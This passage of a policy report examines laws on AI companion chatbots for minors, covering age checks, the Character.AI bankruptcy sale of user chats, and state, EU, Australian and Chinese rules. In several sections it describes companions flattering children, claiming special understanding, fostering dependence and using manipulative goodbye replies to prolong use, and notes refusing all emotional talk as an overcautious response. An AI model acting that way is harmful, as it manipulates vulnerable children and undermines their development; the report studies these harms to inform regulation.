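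As a last step, the company can ask anyone the software turns away for an identity document. They photograph a passport or driving licence, then take a selfie to show that it is theirs. This is the most accurate method and the most intrusive. It excludes adults without documents, and it can attach a legal name to an account where someone confides things they have told nobody else. Stored documents can also leak. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed ID photographs of about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review appeals about age. A separate service can reduce this risk by checking the document, telling the companion app only whether the user is over 18, and deleting the image.

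States differ on how far down this list a company must go. Tobey and colleagues found that in most states the extra duties begin once a provider knows, or should know, that a user is a child. Colorado and Georgia also require providers to estimate ages by "commercially reasonable" methods, though Georgia requires this only in proportion to the risk that a user will reach features that may generate sexually explicit content. Georgia's approach makes sense, because a mistake about a user's age does little damage if the user is only getting help with French verbs.

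### What happened at Character.AI

Character.AI excluded minors from its main product before any American law required it to. The company, which former Google researchers founded in 2021, lets users create characters and publish them for others to talk to. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25. In the meantime it limited them to two hours a day and offered them other features, including interactive stories. This was a ban on a function, under the distinction made earlier. Giella reported that the company called its steps "more conservative than our peers".

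Teenagers who wrote about the decision on the company's Reddit forum had mixed feelings. One was furious but also happy, because the ban might finally end what they called an addiction. Another was disappointed but thought the decision was right, because people their age were getting addicted. Such posts come from the most involved users and can't show how the typical teenager felt. They suggest that some young users wanted a limit they had not managed to set for themselves, which a ban provides better than a reminder does. But a girl who can't calm down without her companion loses it permanently, and a month's notice gives her little time to find another way of coping. No study seems to have followed the excluded teenagers to see whether they spent more time with friends or switched to another app.

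Less than a year later, Character Technologies filed for protection from its creditors. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) reproduces the notice from the federal bankruptcy court in Delaware, which dates the filing to October 12, 2026 (case 26-11603). In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform if it found no suitable buyer. Disney had already hired 66 of the company's 86 employees, according to Stenlund (2026) in *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. The company had also faced lawsuits and weak revenue, so its failure should not be attributed simply to excluding minors.

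Character.AI's largest remaining asset of interest to parents was the text its users had typed. The federal official who oversees bankruptcies and 39 states asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman to advise on the sale of user data. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the company replied that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer, and the judge encouraged an appointment but did not require one. The company then chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which had existed for one day, as its lead bidder. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reported that the company's privacy promises would end when the deal closed.

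The package covered more than 21 million American accounts. It included the chats, IP addresses, location-related data and the internal risk scores the company had given to flagged users (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The chats of a teenager who had once written about suicide might have been sold along with their risk score. Oregon's attorney general objected that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*). A lawyer quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly* described bankruptcy as a way to escape privacy obligations free of charge.

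The states seem to have won part of what they wanted. On December 2, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction, would keep the platform running, and would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. But *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* does not explain what will happen to the minors' records after the sale. The court was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8, and the company hoped to complete it by the end of the month.

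It also doesn't explain how the company will recognize them. A boy who gave a false date of birth in 2024 has an adult's account, so his chats may go to the buyer with the rest. A girl who was 16 when she confided in a character and is 18 now may no longer count as an under-18 user. The states had asked the court to protect chats that users "created when they were minors", which would cover her. Errors in age assurance therefore still matter after a company stops serving children, and a company that collects face and passport data to keep children out has more data that a future buyer might want.

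### What a ban would cost, and who would pay

Critics argue that bans deprive minors of useful tools. Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, accepts that suicides and other tragedies show a need for regulation. But in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), she advises against banning chatbots for all minors, checking every user's age, restricting content or setting time limits. In her view, legislators are copying failed social media policies that cut children off from a technology's benefits instead of targeting its risks. New York's Business Council similarly said the state's bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

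The strength of this objection depends on what the ban covers. If it covers only products marketed as companions, a teenager can still use ChatGPT for algebra, for an embarrassing question about puberty and for rehearsing an apology. She would lose a character that claims to love her, and there is little evidence that such a character does a teenager lasting good. The loss would mainly affect isolated teenagers who find the character easier to talk to than anyone they know.

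A ban limited to companion apps, though, may only move minors to general chatbots. Most young people who use AI for company already prefer general chatbots, and those are not reliably safe either. Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, describes an October 2026 test in which the Center for Countering Digital Harm put 30 questions about suicide, eating disorders and drugs to each of four ChatGPT accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Researchers judged 41% of the first answers harmful. That rose to 82% after they spent up to 20 more minutes pressing on each question that had first received a safe answer. OpenAI objected that the method is not applied consistently across AI products, and no ordinary child asks those 30 questions. In the comparison JCOTS described, general chatbots also handled adolescent emergencies far better than companion apps. A minor who moves from a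 companion app to ChatGPT in a crisis may well be better off, though still not safe.

Supporters of a ban could respond by widening it to any chatbot capable of meeting social needs. That would address migration to other chatbots, but minors would also lose help with algebra and answers to questions about puberty, so the objection about lost benefits would again apply in full. Banning companion functions in every chatbot would avoid this dilemma better than banning either group of products. ChatGPT could then help a 14-year-old with an essay but not act as his girlfriend.

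Free expression is another difficulty in the United States. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reported that civil liberties groups consider the GUARD Act overly broad. The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in 2011, but in 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check ages. A ban on sexual role-play with minors resembles the Texas law, while a ban on Inspector Vane looks more like the video game ban, unless courts decide that a chatbot's output isn't protected speech. The judge in the Setzer case declined to treat it as speech at an early stage of the case, which settled before the question was resolved.

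Adults object that companions can't exclude children without checking everyone's age. A 40-year-old who uses a companion after a divorce may not want to show it his passport. Ambrose proposes a "child flag" instead. Parents could mark a device as a child's, the device would signal this to apps and websites, and those with age-restricted content would have to block the child. Adults would not have to prove their age. She also wants better parental controls, and gives the CHATBOT Act, a Senate bill from April 2026, some credit for letting parents set time limits and turn off rewards and notifications. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, by contrast, attacks the bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (2026).

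Ambrose's flag is also an access rule, and she and the GUARD Act's supporters disagree partly about what an app should assume when it doesn't know a user's age. Under her proposal, the app treats anyone without a flag as an adult. This protects children whose parents are attentive and good with settings, but not children whose parents don't know they are up late talking to a character. A strict age check would protect both groups by treating everyone as a child until they prove otherwise, but it would inconvenience every adult.

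Chatbots need not treat unverified users as children for everything they do. The case for doing so is strongest for the few functions that are dangerous to a child, such as romantic role-play. An adult who has to prove his age before starting a romantic role-play loses a few minutes and some privacy, and can decide whether it's worth it. Requiring the same check before he asks how to descale a kettle would take almost as much of his time and privacy and protect nobody. The GUARD Act's requirement that all chatbots verify ages goes well beyond the dangerous functions.

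## Conduct rules for companions that minors may use

Minors will keep talking to companions, either because the law allows it or because age checks fail. Conduct rules are meant to protect them. American states have written many of these rules since 2025. The early ones mainly required notices that a companion is software, while the newest ban flattery.

### Seven kinds of rule

| Kind of rule | Harm it targets | What it addresses | Example |
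|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A child responds to software as though somebody cared | Comfort | An hourly notice that the companion is an AI |
| Sexual content | Explicit material or role-play reaches a child | Content | A filter on sexual role-play |
| Crisis response | A child who mentions suicide gets encouragement or no help | Content | A referral to a crisis line |
| Engagement rewards | A child keeps chatting to earn something | Dependence | A ban on points at random intervals |
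| Emotional manipulation | A child feels guilty about leaving, or turns away from people | Comfort and dependence | A ban on simulated loneliness |
| Memory and notifications | A child grows more attached, or returns because the app sent a message | Comfort and dependence | Memory switched off by default |
| Parental controls | A child overuses a companion and nobody steps in | Mostly dependence | A daily limit that only a parent can lift |

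A regulator can enforce a content rule by reading what the companion wrote. Comfort is harder to regulate, because "I'm here for you" may be kind in one conversation and manipulative in another. Dependence is a change in the child that the transcript doesn't show, so legislators regulate things they expect to cause it, such as long sessions and rewards.

A conduct rule can be very narrow. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1263* barred companies from giving minors points "at unpredictable intervals" to encourage engagement. Unpredictable payouts make slot machines hard to walk away from, and a companion that awarded a friendship badge after a random number of messages would work the same way. That wording would still allow a badge for every seventh consecutive day of chatting, because the reward is predictable, even though a child might chat on days when she'd rather not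 just to keep her streak.

### California's first law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Some of its requirements protect every user. Operators must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and must refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many referrals they made.

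When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the child that the companion is an AI, repeat this at least every three hours with a reminder to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. The last duty covers only explicit images and direct statements that the child should engage in sexual conduct, so a companion could arguably write an explicit scene with a 14-year-old without breaching it. The break reminder also comes late. A child who starts chatting at nine in the evening could go without one until midnight.

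Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) points out that the law also lacks the bans on manipulative engagement techniques that Washington and Oregon have since passed. A companion could ask a child not to log off and still comply, as long as the app had told the child that the companion was an AI.

### Adam's Law

California has already replaced those three duties. On September 10, 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, presumably named after Adam Raine. Eichen and Leong (*Adam's Law*, 2026) note that the statute keeps SB 243's definition of a companion and so probably covers some general chatbots. Most of its duties start on July 1, 2027, and apply only to operators that admit children (statute text in GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

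Adam's Law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, but their replacements do not start until six months later. For those six months, unless another statute fills the gap, California's companion laws will not require break reminders or measures against sexual content for minors. The crisis protocol and the general disclosure rule will stay in force.

From July, a child's account must start with persistent memory and push notifications switched off. The app must limit each session to one hour and total daily use of all the operator's companions to two hours. Only a parent with a linked account can change these defaults. The memory rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds, who may reopen old conversations as long as the company doesn't use those conversations to build a lasting profile. The law also seems to allow memory by default at that age if the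 company has effective guardrails.

A companion can't use persistent memory with a child unless a parent has switched it on, but information needed to keep the child safe doesn't count as persistent memory. With memory off, a companion could still take into account that a girl mentioned self-harm last week, but it couldn't ask how her audition went on Tuesday.

The time limits are crude. All five 15-year-olds in the outage example would stay under the daily limit, and the girl who opens the app for a few minutes whenever she panics would not reach the session limit or trigger a break prompt.

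Adam's Law also requires reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour. Some concern content, such as encouraging self-harm, drug use or disordered eating. Others concern the relationship itself. A companion may not:

- claim to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- express romantic interest in the child
- claim to understand the child because of a special relationship
- discourage breaks or suggest that the child needs to return often
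- ask for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going
- encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support
- praise the child out of proportion to the context

This list would cover several of the manipulative replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and his co-authors tested, such as a companion's claim that it needs the user. The reply that kept people longest, a hint that the companion has one more thing to say, is harder to prohibit under the list. It expresses no feeling and doesn't openly discourage a break, so an enforcer would have to argue that making a child curious amounts to discouraging one.

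### Assessments and audits

An operator must write an assessment of the risks to children before releasing a new companion or materially changing an existing one. It must summarize its tests for each harm the law covers, describe its methods, and, if it relied only on public benchmarks, justify that choice. It must then take and document measures that reasonably reduce the risks it found. Operators that admit children must also publish a child safety policy explaining how they prevent these harms and meet the law's other requirements.

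If this had been the law in April 2025, OpenAI would probably have had to assess the update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. It's less clear that the assessment would have treated flattery as a risk, because the law covers psychological harm only if it is foreseeable, severe, and harmful to "a reasonable child". Distressed children seem most likely to become dependent on a companion, and they may be affected by promises that a reasonable child might dismiss. Dependence also takes time to develop, so a company can test for manipulative replies before release but can hardly test how they will affect children after six months.

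An independent auditor must check the operator's compliance. The first audit is due by January 1, 2029, or before launch if the operator starts later, and further audits are due every two years. An operator also needs an audit before releasing a major change if its own assessment shows that the change increases the risk to children. The public will see only a high-level summary, and the attorney general needs cause to demand the full report. The statute contains two versions of the audit rules, and which one applies depends on what happens to another bill, AB 1405, but both set the same timetable.

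Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. The exemption partly answers a trade group's objection, reported in the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups. But the early audits will cover companies such as OpenAI and Google and probably miss most specialist companion apps, the group with the weaker record on adolescent emergencies in the comparison JCOTS described.

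Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can sue over the defaults, the crisis protocol and the 14 behaviours, but not over a missing risk assessment. A claim for emotional harm requires "serious emotional distress", which may exclude a girl who is unhappily attached to a companion for a year but still goes to school.

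The law also bars operators from selling children's personal information or using what a child says in a chat to target advertising. It doesn't define "sell", so a court might have to decide whether the term covers a bankruptcy auction like Character.AI's.

### How the twelve state laws differ

Tobey and colleagues counted 12 state companion laws in September 2026. The laws in California, Hawaii and New York were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require operators to disclose that the companion is an AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. All except New York's first law and Rhode Island's law add stricter duties toward minors.

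States differ on how often companions must give reminders and to whom. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, five states require a reminder every three hours for all users, and four require it only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require reminders every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. Nobody has shown that such reminders help young users, so the differences probably reflect legislators' guesses.

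The differences in crisis rules matter more. Most laws require a referral, such as a crisis line number. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a procedure for users in repeated or severe crisis. Oregon requires operators to use clinical expertise to decide what the companion does when a user has received the number and keeps talking about suicide. A referral alone is not enough for that user. OpenAI argued in the Raine case that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed Adam Raine to seek help, which would satisfy a referral requirement but not a rule like Oregon's.

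Washington's law targets manipulation most directly. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* lists techniques that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent when the user is a minor, including prompting the child to return for emotional support, excessive praise, imitating a romantic partnership, and simulating loneliness or distress. The law groups these techniques by their shared effect of starting or prolonging an emotional relationship with the user.

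The laws also differ in which products they cover and who is responsible for a failure. Five states cover any bot that simulates human conversation, while most of the others cover only bots with human-like features and a continuing relationship with the user. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported that five of six near-identical state bills exempted chatbots contained in another service, which could have excluded a companion built into a social media app. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, an advocacy group, worried that legislators would believe they had fixed the problem while minors remained unprotected.

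Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska protect the developer of a language model from liability when another company builds an unlawful product with it, according to the law firm ZwillGen. This protection makes sense for a persona or a notification, which the app's operator designs, but less sense for sycophancy, which may come from the developer's training and which a small operator may be unable to remove.

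### New York's twelve prohibitions

New York's first companion law, passed in 2025, requires reminders every three hours and referrals to crisis services. The public radio station WSHU (2025) reported that fines under the law would help pay for suicide prevention. Governor Hochul signed a much stricter law for minors on October 28, 2026. Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that it takes effect on January 1, 2027, which gives companies about two months to prepare.

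The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists 12 "unsafe AI companion features". Several resemble items in Adam's Law, such as promoting self-harm or encouraging secrecy, but New York's wording is broader. It bars any output suggesting that a companion has emotions, whereas Adam's Law bars the companion from claiming them. It also forbids all flattery and sycophancy, not just the disproportionate praise that California forbids. The list also includes personal opinions, unprompted questions about a child's emotions, and any implication of a personal or professional relationship. The rules apply to nearly any generative AI that holds a conversation, which is why the state's Business Council called the definition too broad, Bloomberg Government reported.

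Read literally, the first item would prohibit the detective game described earlier. It covers outputs suggesting that the companion is a "fictional individual or character" who is human, which includes Inspector Vane even if he never tells the girl he missed her. The attorney general can issue regulations and may exempt obvious fiction. But LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Hochul said at the signing that minors would no longer have access to chatbots "that pretend to be their friends". On her account, the law is meant to end AI companionship for minors rather than make it safer.

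Under the memory rule, a companion may not use anything personal that a child told it more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. The rule has no exception for safety. If a girl mentions at breakfast that she has been cutting herself and opens a new session that evening, the companion may not draw on what she said.

States differ on who controls a companion's memory. California gives parents control. Colorado's draft rules would give it to the minor, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. New York gives nobody control, at least for personal matters.

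Only New York's attorney general can sue under the new law. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The total penalty depends heavily on what counts as one violation. Suppose a chatbot sends New York's minors a million replies a day and flatters them in one of every 1,000. If each flattering reply is a violation, the maximum penalty is $25 million a day. A company could argue that the law prohibits "design features" and that an occasional compliment isn't one. But the law applies to features that produce such outputs "at any point" in an interaction, and it has no exception for companies that took reasonable measures.

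Levy quotes Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, calling the bill "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country". Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of its categories are broad or undefined, leaving it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

### Rules in Europe, Australia and China

The European Union regulates companions through general laws. Its AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025, including those that exploit vulnerabilities due to age. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A companion that keeps a teenager chatting for another minute by saying it exists only for them would rarely meet that test. Hundreds of such minutes might meet it, but a regulator would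 have to prove the cumulative harm, which would be difficult because the evidence about minors is limited.

The AI Act also requires that people be told by their first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, but it doesn't require reminders. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires online platforms to protect minors, and defines a platform as a service that spreads users' information to the public. That definition fits an app's public gallery of characters better than a private chat with one of them. Neither law limits a companion's memory, notifications or session length.

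Australia's online safety codes, which have applied to AI companions since March 2026, concentrate on content. They restrict sexually explicit chat and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. A companion could probably tell a 13-year-old that it couldn't live without her and still comply, as long as it avoided those subjects.

China's internet regulator targeted dependence in its December 2025 draft rules for human-like AI services. The draft forbade companies from designing services to replace social contact or induce dependence. It called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use, an easy way to leave, and a special mode for minors. It also called for companies to recognize when users were becoming dependent and to intervene. Such intervention addresses the harm more directly than a time limit does, but a company would have to monitor children's emotional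 conversations closely to comply.

### Telling dependence from warmth

Colorado's law shows how hard it is to define emotional dependence in a statute. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*, which takes effect in January 2027, requires operators to take measures to prevent statements that "simulate emotional dependence". This could mean statements in which the companion pretends to need the child, such as "I'll be lonely without you", which an enforcer could identify by reading the replies. It could also mean anything the companion says that makes the child need it, in which case an enforcer would have to know how the child was affected.

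Colorado House Democrats described the law in the second way, as preventing chatbots from creating dependence by claiming to be human or by engaging in romance, sexual conversation or role-play. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) adds responses that simulate "isolation from real-world supports". This addition is useful because an enforcer can see in a transcript whether a companion steered a child away from other people. The department planned an October 26 hearing on the proposed rules, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

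Another approach is to restrict replies according to their purpose. The Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225*, a version of the state's law, targeted excessive praise "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". The Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* objected that standards like this are subjective and would make compliance "a guessing game". That is a fair criticism of "excessive", but "designed" is less subjective because companies keep records of how they train their models. A company that had trained its companion as Chai did, to send whichever reply was most likely to get an answer, would find it hard to deny that it meant to prolong use.

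To test the laws of California and New York, suppose the 13-year-old who didn't make the team writes to his companion the next evening, "Still feel awful. Can I talk to you about it again tomorrow?" Here are three invented replies.

| Reply | California (from July 2027) | New York (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes. I'm sorry it still hurts. What was the worst part of today?" | Probably allowed, since "I'm sorry" is ordinary politeness | Unclear, since "I'm sorry" may suggest human emotion and the question invites him to say more about his feelings |
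| "Always. Nobody gets you the way I do, so come to me whenever you feel like this." | Prohibited, because it claims a special understanding and encourages reliance | Prohibited, because it implies a personal relationship |
| "Yes. Last week you said your aunt cheered you up after the maths test. Could you ring her tonight?" | Allowed if a parent has switched memory on | Prohibited, because it uses something personal from an earlier session |

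New York's law prohibits the reply most likely to make the boy dependent. Colorado's does too, though on a narrow reading it might not, because the companion never pretends to need him. But New York's law also prohibits the only reply that sends him to another person, and it is unclear whether it allows the plainly kind one. A company facing $25,000 per violation might settle for "I'm an AI. You can start a new conversation tomorrow," which would be safe for the company but give the boy neither sympathy nor a suggestion.

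California's wording is better for this boy, but "encouraging reliance" could also describe the first reply if the companion gave it every night for months, and no single message would show when the companion began to break the rule. An enforcer would do better to look for a pattern across messages. A regulator could adapt the scripted goodbyes used by De Freitas and colleagues by having a simulated child ask to rely on the companion, then counting how often it claims to understand her best, discourages her from leaving, or ignores an aunt she has just mentioned.

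One sign of ordinary warmth is that it doesn't depend on the child staying. If a companion is equally kind when she wants to talk and when she says goodnight, its kindness isn't a means of keeping her there. Testing companions with scripted goodbyes would catch manipulation but not all attachment. The adults studied by Kirk and colleagues became most attached to a moderately warm AI, and a companion could pass every such test and still have that effect.

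### What parents can see

Much of California's approach depends on parents, who can lift the time limits, switch on memory, or block a child under 16 completely. They can use these powers well only if they know what the companion is for. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,489 posts from two Reddit forums for teenagers with 139 from six parenting forums, all about young people's use of companions and dated from January 2023 to July 2026. A language model classified the posts, and the researchers checked a sample of its classifications against their own.

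| What the post mentioned | Teenage forums | Parenting forums |
|---|---|---|
| Use for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Romantic or sexual use | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

Berkane and colleagues attribute the pattern to what parents can observe. A parent may notice that a boy is still awake at 1 a.m., and explicit messages stand out to anyone who scrolls through a chat. A girl's conversation about a fight with her friend looks like any other chat and leaves no signs elsewhere. The measures parents described also focus on what they can observe. Of the parents' posts, 39% mentioned restricting use and 37% mentioned supervision, mostly reading chat logs. About 32% mentioned discussing rules or risks with the child, and only 3% mentioned using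 the AI together.

Posts are an imperfect guide to what people know. Parents tend to post when something has gone wrong, so a mother who knows her son confides in a chatbot and doesn't mind has little reason to write about it. Some parents were describing young children, and nobody verified the teenagers' ages. With only 139 posts from parents, the smaller differences could also be due to chance. The gap over sexual content is too large to be chance, and the explanation is plausible, but a survey of parents and their own children would test the explanation better.

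If the explanation is right, the usual parental controls mostly help with what parents already notice. Time limits address late nights and content filters address explicit messages, but neither helps a parent see that a child has stopped confiding in anyone else. Giving parents the full chat log would reveal this, but it would take away the privacy that made the child willing to talk, and one parent in the study already knew that her daughter was deleting chats. Berkane and colleagues argue for more open conversation instead of closer monitoring.

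A reasonable compromise might be to give parents a summary. An app could tell them that their child often uses it for emotional support late at night, without revealing what the child said. Even that could be risky for a child whose parents are the cause of the distress, and adolescents who report emotional abuse also report more dependence on AI. California allows for a similar risk in emergencies by letting an operator that believes a suicide attempt is imminent connect the child to a crisis line instead of alerting a parent.

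California's strict defaults protect the children, possibly many, whose parents have never heard of the app. Parents named a companion app in 24% of their posts, while teenagers did so in 49% of theirs. The defaults are weaker when a parent links an account and relaxes them without knowing much about the companion, or blocks the companion without knowing what the child will lose. The law requires companies to promote their parental controls with reminders and tutorials. A good tutorial would suggest that parents ask the child what they talk to the companion about before changing any settings.

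## A duty of care for young users' development

Suppose a 14-year-old girl tells her companion about every quarrel and worry for eight months. By spring she has stopped taking problems to her mother or her best friend, and she can't sleep when the app goes down for a weekend. The company may not have broken any conduct rule, since she never chats for more than an hour a day and none of the replies contains anything on California's list of 14 forbidden behaviours.

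A duty of care would judge a provider by the effects on young users that the provider could have foreseen, and by what it did about them. The duty could therefore cover harm that builds up slowly, or a manipulative tactic that no legislator thought to list, such as a companion hinting that it has one more thing to say when a user says goodbye. However, someone would have to decide what counts as a good effect on a child, and then measure it.

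### Legal duties, best interests and company promises

In negligence law, an injured person generally has to prove that a company owed them a duty, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. American courts sometimes judge reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

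Suppose an app has 500,000 users under 18. For $200,000 a year, its maker could add a feature that notices when a child relies on the companion night after night and helps the child plan a conversation with someone. If one user in 100,000 would otherwise suffer serious harm, and a court would value each case at $1 million, the expected loss is $5 million, so leaving the feature out is careless. If the risk is one in 10 million, the expected loss is $50,000, and the company can reasonably leave it out.

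The numbers are invented, and nobody knows which risk is closer to the truth for emotional dependence. A company that never studies its young users can then argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, so a useful duty of care has to include a duty to investigate. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes this for the United States, where no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children. Companies would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, evaluate their products for it and publish the results.

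Disclaimers are another obstacle to suing. At the Brookings panel *AI Companion Bots as a Public Health Issue* (2026), the law professor Sara Gerke pointed out that companies deny offering psychological advice while knowing that people use chatbots for it. She suggested a fiduciary duty, like a doctor's duty to a patient, because the company knows far more than a vulnerable user does. That would be stricter than reasonable care because a fiduciary has to put the other person's interests first. A company couldn't, for example, weigh its income from late-night chats against a child's sleep.

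Another panellist, Gaia Bernstein, thought even a duty of loyalty would do too little, because it leaves the product on sale. She would treat a ban for minors as a recall, which ends when the company makes the product safe. When the moderator asked which single measure they would impose the next day, all three experts chose an age limit or a ban. But a regulator would need to know how a recalled companion affects children to decide whether it is safe enough to return, so a recall needs much the same tests as a duty of care.

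The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) makes the child's best interests a primary consideration in all actions concerning children. It binds every UN member except the United States, which has not ratified it, and it mostly reaches companies through national law. Britain's privacy regulator, for example, has a code that requires online services to make children's best interests a primary consideration in their design.

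An assessment of a child's best interests covers benefits as well as harms. If a company responds to a duty of care by making its companion refuse all talk about feelings, it probably reduces its risk of lawsuits, because children are unlikely to sue over conversations they never had. A best-interests assessment would also have to count any benefit a lonely child lost as a result. It would have to consider the child's own views too, since the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children a right to be heard.

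A company can rewrite its voluntary principles for its product's behavior whenever it likes, and a child usually can't sue just because a reply departs from them. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that large AI companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Published principles may still matter in court, because a company that has warned its own engineers against encouraging dependence will struggle to argue that dependence was unforeseeable.

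### Wellbeing as a capacity

Neugnot-Cerioli's 2026 report on adolescents suggests what a provider should try to protect. The experts she consulted described wellbeing as the capacity to do the work of adolescence, which includes learning social norms from real feedback, forming an identity among peers, exercising judgment, and tolerating frustration and discomfort. By this definition, a girl whose companion calms her every night may be getting worse even if she reports feeling better, because she is less able to cope with a quarrel on her own.

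A school experiment that Neugnot-Cerioli cites shows that students can do better with help without becoming more capable. High school students practised mathematics with a tutor built on GPT-4, now a very old language model, and did better while they had it. Those whose tutor worked like ordinary ChatGPT did worse once they lost access, while those whose tutor gave hints largely avoided this problem. Nobody has shown that comfort from a companion has the same effect, but the experiment suggests that a good way to find out is to test what young people can do when the companion isn't there.

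A provider could meet a duty to protect this capacity without making its companion frustrating to use. The theory that friction helps adolescents develop is about their dealings with people, so the companion could help the girl prepare for a difficult talk with her friend.

The report began with questions from companies' product teams, who wanted to know how human a persona should be, when a chatbot should refuse a request, how often it should remind users that it isn't a person, and whether time limits work. Seventeen named experts in fields such as child development, mental health and online safety then helped recast these as questions about how a relationship with software changes over time. At a two-day workshop, company staff, child-safety groups and academics compared possible answers. A later meeting in Paris included OpenAI, Google, UNICEF and the French government.

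The method produces results that engineers can act on, but it let the companies whose products are in question help choose the problems and set the limits. The experts also included Thao Ha and Pilyoung Kim, whose research has shaped this debate, so their agreement with that research isn't independent confirmation of it. Neugnot-Cerioli presents the result as a prototype that cannot prove long-term effects, and acknowledges that young people had no structural role in making it.

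### From tool to relationship

The workshop placed chatbot behavior on a scale from a tool that supports a teenager's life to something that resembles a relationship. Designers can move a chatbot along this scale by adjusting three kinds of cue. Anthropomorphic cues make the chatbot seem like a person with feelings or a body. Interactional cues concern how the chatbot conducts the conversation, including whether it flatters the user or helps them think. Relational cues are the chatbot's claims of friendship, loyalty or a special bond.

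In one exercise, a teenager complains that her best friend gets jealous when she talks to other people. Both sample replies advise her to talk to her friend when they are calm, and suggest the same words. The tool-like reply ends by recommending that she talk to a trusted adult if she feels stuck. In the relationship-like reply, the chatbot claims to have been through the same thing "at your age" and asks her to report back so that they can plan her next message together. Workshop groups consistently judged the relationship-like reply riskier, although its advice was just as sound.

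This result supports the idea that a list of forbidden topics would miss something. It doesn't show which cue matters, because the replies differed in several ways at once. The judges were also adults imagining a teenager's reaction.

The participants agreed on seven limits for users under 18. According to Neugnot-Cerioli, AI systems should not:

- be sexual or romantic, even in role-play
- encourage over-reliance or claim that only they understand the user
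- leave doubt about whether they are human or have feelings
- agree so automatically that the user stops reflecting
- give bold advice when they know little about the situation
- respond weakly to self-harm and similar dangers, without a clear route to human help
- use traps that discourage the user from leaving

Most of these resemble rules that states have since passed, but the limit on bold advice is less familiar. If a boy asks only "Should I stop talking to my dad?", his father might be nagging him about homework or hitting him. The companion should find out more or answer cautiously, because bold advice could send him away from a parent or back to a dangerous one.

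The workshop left open how much empathy a chatbot should express, whether it may use phrases such as "I want to help", and whether the same limits should apply to fictional characters. These gaps matter because adults in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues became most attached to a moderately warm AI. The workshop participants firmly agreed on the extremes but not on the middle range, where attachment may be strongest.

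### When a safeguard should trigger

Even people who agree on the dangers may disagree about when a provider should act. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 Americans, five of them in a pilot. The main study included 13 experts with training or work experience in developmental psychology and eight parents of young people aged 13 to 21. Each main interview took two to three hours, usually over two sessions, though four experts completed only part of theirs.

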